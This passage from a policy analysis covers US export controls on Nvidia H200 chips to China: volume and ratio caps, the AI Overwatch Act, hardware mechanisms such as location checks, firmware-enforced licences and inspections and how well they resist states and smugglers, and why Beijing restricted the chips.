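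A cap could also depend on how far ahead the seller is. BIS comes close to this when it says its conditions are meant to ensure that the buyer's AI computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". A cap of half of American H200 sales serves that aim only loosely, since American companies also have Blackwell chips and China also has Huawei chips.

Suppose the seller instead insists on having five times as much computing power as the rival. In the first year the seller has 10 million H200 equivalents, so the rival may have 2.0 million. The rival gets 1.7 million from other sources, which leaves 300,000 for licensed sales. A year later the seller has 20 million, so the rival may have 4.0 million. If the rival's other sources have grown to 2.5 million, the allowance for licensed chips is 1.5 million in all, five times what it was. The rival can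 now have twice as much computing power as before, even though the seller still has five times as much as the rival.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the seller fears. Protecting the ratio makes sense if the seller worries about losing a race, or about a war in which both sides use AI. But if it worries about a model good enough to help with a biological weapon or to break into a power grid, the rival's absolute level matters more, and a fivefold lead offers little protection.

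A ratio is also hard to check, because the seller must estimate how many chips the rival has. ChinaTalk's 90 per cent range for China ran from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100 equivalents, a gap more than three times the total BIS had approved. A seller who used the bottom of that range could wrongly believe it was preserving a comfortable lead. Location checks on chips in other countries would narrow the estimate of smuggled chips, but Huawei's output would stay uncertain.

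### Congress and the numbers

BIS wrote the January rule without asking Congress and could rewrite it the same way. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block a chip export licence by passing a joint resolution, much as it can block arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, a week after the rule came out. The bill sets two thresholds of chip power, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. An exporter would need a licence to sell chips above the lower threshold, and could not sell chips above the higher one to countries of concern at all.

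The bill has changed since then. The January text banned Blackwell sales to China for at least two years (The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia’s China win* (2026)), and the December version bans them for at least 18 months. If that version became law at the end of 2026, the ban could lapse in mid-2028. Senator Jim Banks got the bill into the Senate's version of the defence package in July (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)).

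David Sacks opposed the January version of the bill because he thought it would limit what the president could do. Darrell Issa, a Republican on the committee who voted "present", told colleagues that "Congress is not a good regulator" and wanted any review to come at the start of the licensing process so it would not hold up production. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, would have preferred to ban the H200 outright but thought the bill would at least delay sales.

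Neither threshold limits the number of chips. A company could stay below the higher one and sell as many H200s as BIS would license, unless Congress blocked particular licences. Congress would have 30 days to object by joint resolution, which the president can normally veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 both houses voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump vetoed the resolutions. Reviewing licences one at a time also makes it easy to lose sight of the total, because an application for 75,000 chips may look modest even if it is the twelfth of its kind. Members would need a running count of approvals and deliveries, and in 2026 the public had to wait six months for a count of approvals.

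Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that Nvidia has asked Congress and the administration to decide which chips may go to countries of concern, and how many. This is a big change in the company's position. According to Faisal, Banks told Huang at the hearing on 3 December that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight an earlier bill of his, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Nvidia could gain from a fixed number, even a low one, because its Chinese business has stopped and started repeatedly since 2025. A number set in law would also be harder for a president to raise during trade talks.

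Congress could start from the cautious version of the break-even calculation, which assumes that licensed chips don't replace any other chips. If it capped the increase at 10 per cent of ChinaTalk's median estimate of China's computing power, the limit would be 280,000 H200s in total. Using the low end of ChinaTalk's range, the limit would be 180,000, and using the high end, 480,000. BIS had approved 880,000 by May.

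## Would the mechanisms survive in a rival's hands, and would it accept them?

A volume cap is enforced mostly before the chips leave the seller, but location checks, meters and built-in limits have to keep working for years afterwards, on hardware the rival owns and in buildings it guards. The rival's government also has to let the chips in, and Beijing has been suspicious even of Nvidia chips that the company says contain no such controls.

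### What the hardware needs

A location check depends on a secret key that the chip's owner cannot read. If the owner could copy the key, another machine could respond in the chip's place, and the timing would no longer show where the chip was. Meters and licences also depend on the firmware, because an owner who could rewrite it could change the count or remove the lock. The usual protection is to make the chip reject, at startup, any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed.

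Keys and signatures guard against software attacks, but an owner can also open the chip. Tamper evidence, such as a seal, leaves a lasting sign that someone has opened the chip. Tamper response makes the chip erase its keys or disable itself. A seller who relies on seals also needs occasional inspections to check them.

| Protection | Where it exists |
|---|---|
| Protected key | On Nvidia's H100, fused into the chip at manufacture |
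| Signed firmware | On the H100, which checks the signature when it starts |
| Attestation (signed self-reports) | On the H100, though Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool supports it only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Tamper evidence | Inspectors could put seals on servers, but the H100's own security features do not cover physical attack |
| Tamper response | In designs such as FlexHEG, with prototypes only of parts |
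| Inspection | Possible now, if the buyer's government agrees |

The H200 presumably has the same security features as the H100. Nvidia built them for cloud companies, whose customers share machines and want to keep their data private from one another. Ansari quotes RAND's warning that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Ansari also calls the gap between commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state "substantial", though narrowing.

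Tamper response would close part of that gap. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version of it is feasible, but they think strong physical security could take several years and that early versions may have to settle for less. They would also have to avoid false alarms, since each one could destroy an honest owner's $27,000 chip.

### A smuggler and a state laboratory

Suppose a smuggler has five H200 servers, which hold 40 chips and are worth about $4.5 million at October 2026 black-market prices. If the chips needed licences to run, the smuggler would have to defeat the lock or get licences another way. Ansari judges that protected keys and signed firmware, properly enforced, can in principle hold off commercial evaders, who mostly look for software weaknesses. A better-funded criminal group could attempt selective physical attacks with equipment anyone can buy, but few would pay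 for that to unlock 40 chips when they could steal or smuggle something without a lock.

A state has specialist laboratories, plenty of spare chips to ruin, and the chips' whole working life to experiment on them. Ansari expects such laboratories to be able to defeat the protections on individual chips, but considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of them. Suppose a laboratory could unlock ten chips a week, a rate that is invented but not obviously unreasonable. It would need 144 years to unlock 75,000.

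That reassurance holds only if every chip has to be attacked separately. A flaw in the design or firmware might affect every chip of the same model, and once somebody had found it, reusing it could take very little effort. Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors, is a discouraging precedent because researchers kept finding new weaknesses in it. Nvidia could correct faulty firmware with an update, but a rival that benefited from the fault would have no reason to install the update unless the chip stopped working without it. If the flaw were in cryptography built into the circuits, the only fix might be a new chip.

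Ansari worries more about the supply chain, where a hidden change during design, packaging or manufacture could affect an entire production run. Because the chips are made in Taiwan, Beijing should find this harder to do than if they were made in China. The January rule's laboratory tests would not necessarily catch such a change, since they are meant to confirm a chip's speed.

A stricter limit is also more valuable to break. If licences held 100,000 H200s to the output of 10,000, breaking the limit would release computing power that would otherwise cost about $2.4 billion. A government could justify funding a large laboratory to gain that much. A limit that reduced the chips' output by only a tenth would be worth about $270 million to break, still far more than the value of the smuggler's whole stock.

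Because no chip is likely to resist a state indefinitely, Ansari proposes a standard closer to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors try to detect cheating rather than make it physically impossible. Physical attacks on many chips would be hard to hide from such inspectors. Suppose the buyer has altered 1 per cent of its 75,000 chips and an examination always reveals it. The chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one altered chip is

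1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent.

If the buyer had altered only 75 chips, the inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance, but 75 chips would add little to a national AI programme. If the examination destroyed the chips, a sample of 300 would cost about $8 million. Software attacks are a harder problem because they might leave nothing for an inspector to see. Ansari also cites an assessment that the most demanding kind of audit, with short-notice visits and destructive tests, was not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

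### Failures the seller can see

The harm from a broken mechanism depends partly on whether the seller notices.

| Mechanism | Failure the seller would notice | Failure the seller could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Replies stop or arrive too late | Another machine replies with the chip's key |
| Offline licence | Requests for new licences stop | Requests continue as usual, but the chip computes beyond its allowance |
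| Meter | Reports stop | The signed total is too low |

A location check can be useful even if a smuggled chip's owner can switch it off, because BIS has reason to investigate a chip that stops responding. The check fails much more seriously if the chip keeps sending false replies, because officials then have misleading evidence that the chip is where it should be.

The same goes for a meter. If 75,000 H200s had done 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days but reported only half of it, and the company declared only that half, the inspector would find no discrepancy, and Washington might approve the next order based on the false figures. The unreported half would be enough for nearly five training runs the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3. An independent electricity meter could expose it, but only if the inspector had tight control over how the company ran its declared work.

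Detecting a failure does not undo it. Suppose Washington lets a company buy 100,000 H200s with licences that limit their combined output to that of 10,000, and somebody breaks the lock after a year. If the chips last five years, the company has full use of all 100,000 for the remaining four. Washington can refuse further sales and withhold support, but it can't recover the chips or the models the company trains on them.

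A seller should allow for this when it decides how many to sell. If there were a one-in-five chance that the lock would fail soon after delivery, the expected supply would be

0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 100,000 = 28,000 chips' worth of computing power,

almost three times what the limit seems to allow. A seller that could not tolerate the worst case would have to cap the sale as if the chips had no lock.

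### The dispute over the H20

China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about hidden controls. On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington had agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain the chip's security risks and submit supporting material. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator said that some American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have "tracking and positioning" functions, and that American AI experts had disclosed that this technology and "remote shutdown" were mature.

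Neither is evidence that the H20 contained a back door, and the notice, as Xinhua reported it, described no specific flaw. The first apparently referred to proposals such as the Chip Security Act, which Congress had not passed. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", according to Fortune (2025). It repeated the denial in August, when Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, questioned the chip's safety (GCN's *China media questions safety of Nvidia H20 chips*).

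Nvidia also rejected adding such controls later. Its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. The company accepted optional software for monitoring and diagnosis, used with the customer's knowledge and consent, but called a hardwired switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". Nvidia aimed the post at American policymakers as much as at Chinese customers, since it argued that mandated switches would damage trust in American technology.

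Even if the denial is true, Beijing still has reason for concern. H100-generation chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and Petrie's design for offline licensing would use a firmware update to add a lock to such chips. An owner could refuse the update, but would miss any security fixes that came with it. The protected keys and signed firmware that make a limit enforceable also make the owner depend on an American company, which must obey American law.

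### Why Beijing restricts the H200

Beijing has resisted the H200 for more than one reason. In January 2026, customs officials turned the chips away, while other officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy any unless necessary. A source in The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now", and the article described Beijing's motives as unclear. HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports* suggested that China might want a stronger bargaining position with Washington, and gave research with universities as an example of a permitted use.

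By July Chinese officials were ready to allow limited purchases if companies explained how many chips they needed and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) attributes the earlier delays partly to a fear that a flood of American processors would hold back China's own chip industry. It adds that Beijing had cited cybersecurity risks, and that soaring demand helped change officials' minds. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, approves each purchase separately, according to Tom's Hardware.

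Distrust of the chips and support for domestic makers would lead to somewhat different policies. A government afraid of hidden controls would be strictest where spying or a sudden shutdown could do the most harm. China's guidance on the H20 fits that fear. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that in August 2025 officials discouraged companies from using the chip, most strongly for government and national security work.

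A government that mainly wanted to protect Huawei would admit American chips where Chinese ones were weakest and keep them out elsewhere. That is closer to Beijing's reported policy of July 2026, which favoured the H200 only for training. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. A back door would be dangerous in a training cluster too, because a company's unreleased models would pass through the cluster. Between January and July, the publicly reported change was in demand for the chips, and there was no report that anyone had found them safer.

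So industrial policy probably explains more of the 2026 restrictions than distrust of the hardware does. The evidence is thin, because most of it comes from unnamed sources and the ministries did not comment to AsiaOne. The motives also overlap. Beijing's reluctance to rely on American technology makes sense even if no chip contains a hidden switch, because Washington can stop selling replacements. Relying on American chips for inference would be particularly risky, since a shortage could disrupt services people use every day.

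Better engineering might reduce Chinese distrust of the chips. Ansari notes that FlexHEG's designers recommend making the security processor's design open source so that outsiders can examine it. Chinese engineers could then look for hidden functions. But openness would not persuade a government to buy American chips if its main aim was to give the order to Huawei.

### Do mandated checks weaken the chips?

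American cybersecurity specialists also object. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which has long opposed back doors in encryption, argued against the original Chip Security Act because the same chips would go into American and allied systems. An attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism could learn where sensitive government or military chips were. If the mechanism could also disable chips, the attacker might shut down a hospital or part of the power grid. Old chips could keep the flaw long after the manufacturer fixed it in new ones.

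Both the centre and Nvidia cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while still allowing the government to access them. A year later, a researcher at AT&T revealed a major flaw in that access system, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

Supporters of location checks reject the comparison with the Clipper chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says in *The Chip Security Act* that a check based on reply times needs only a software update, runs separately from the customer's work, and can neither read data nor slow the chip. The Clipper chip was built to give access to private messages, whereas a location check reveals only roughly where a chip is. The group adds that companies already collect more revealing information, such as power use and temperature.

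That answers most of the objection to location checks. Any software that responds to outside messages adds some risk, but a program that signs a number has far less power than one that can turn off the chip. Governments could also leave the signing program off the chips they use for sensitive work at home, since the bill excludes chips in the United States.

The group goes too far in saying that the bill forbids kill switches. The passage it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring one, and Chinese lawyers would notice that this is not a ban. A location check can also act as a kill switch. Ansari describes a proposal for "region locking", under which a chip would stop working if it could not verify its location. A fault in the location check, or an attack on it, could then disable an honest owner's machines.

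The reply does not cover the usage limits that might satisfy critics of sales to China, because those limits only work if they can stop a chip or inspect its traffic. Careful design, such as requiring several signatures to change the rules, can reduce the risk that somebody else abuses those powers, but it can't remove the powers themselves.

### Stricter limits and reluctant buyers

The features that make a limit persuasive to a critic in Washington are therefore similar to those that make it objectionable in Beijing. A location check places few demands or restrictions on the buyer, but an offline licence lets a Chinese company's data centre run only as long as a foreign government permits. Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative because of concerns about sovereignty, even though the engineering needs only further research. The IAEA can inspect nuclear plants that governments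 have agreed to open, but it cannot switch them off.

A company might accept that risk for a good enough chip. Suppose it expects an H200 to last five years and thinks there is a chance, *p*, that Washington will stop renewing licences after one. The expected working life is

5 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 5 − 4*p* years.

The H200 beats Huawei's Ascend 950DT on speed per dollar by 73 to 50, so on that measure it remains the better purchase until *p* reaches about 40 per cent. Huawei's weaker software would raise that threshold. For inference, the Ascend already offers slightly more memory bandwidth per dollar, so even a small risk of losing the licences counts against the H200.

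Washington would be most likely to withhold licences in a crisis, perhaps over Taiwan, and every licensed chip in China could then stop within weeks. A company can treat this as one business risk among many, but Beijing has to consider that the whole country could lose these chips at once, when it might need them most. Chinese companies' eagerness to buy H200s is therefore a poor guide to whether their government would allow in a version that needs a licence to run.

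Sharing control over a limit could make it more acceptable to China. Petrie and colleagues suggest that restricting or approving certain work could require most or all of a group of governments to agree. If China had a veto over withdrawing licences, it would have less reason to fear a sudden shutdown, but Washington could no longer enforce the terms of the sale by itself. Without that veto, Washington would keep its leverage, but most of Beijing's objection would remain. Ansari finds that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

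Overly strict controls could also help China become independent of American chips sooner. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model of export controls in which very severe rules speed up the rival's own innovation, while lax ones allow persistent evasion. Such a model cannot establish where American policy falls between the two, but the H20 affair suggests that even the mildest mechanism meets political resistance. The Chinese regulator listed tracking as a security concern alongside remote shutdown, although tracking alone cannot stop a chip from working. The H200s that Beijing began to admit in August 2026 had no announced location checks, so Beijing has not yet had to choose between accepting a compulsory check and going without the chips.
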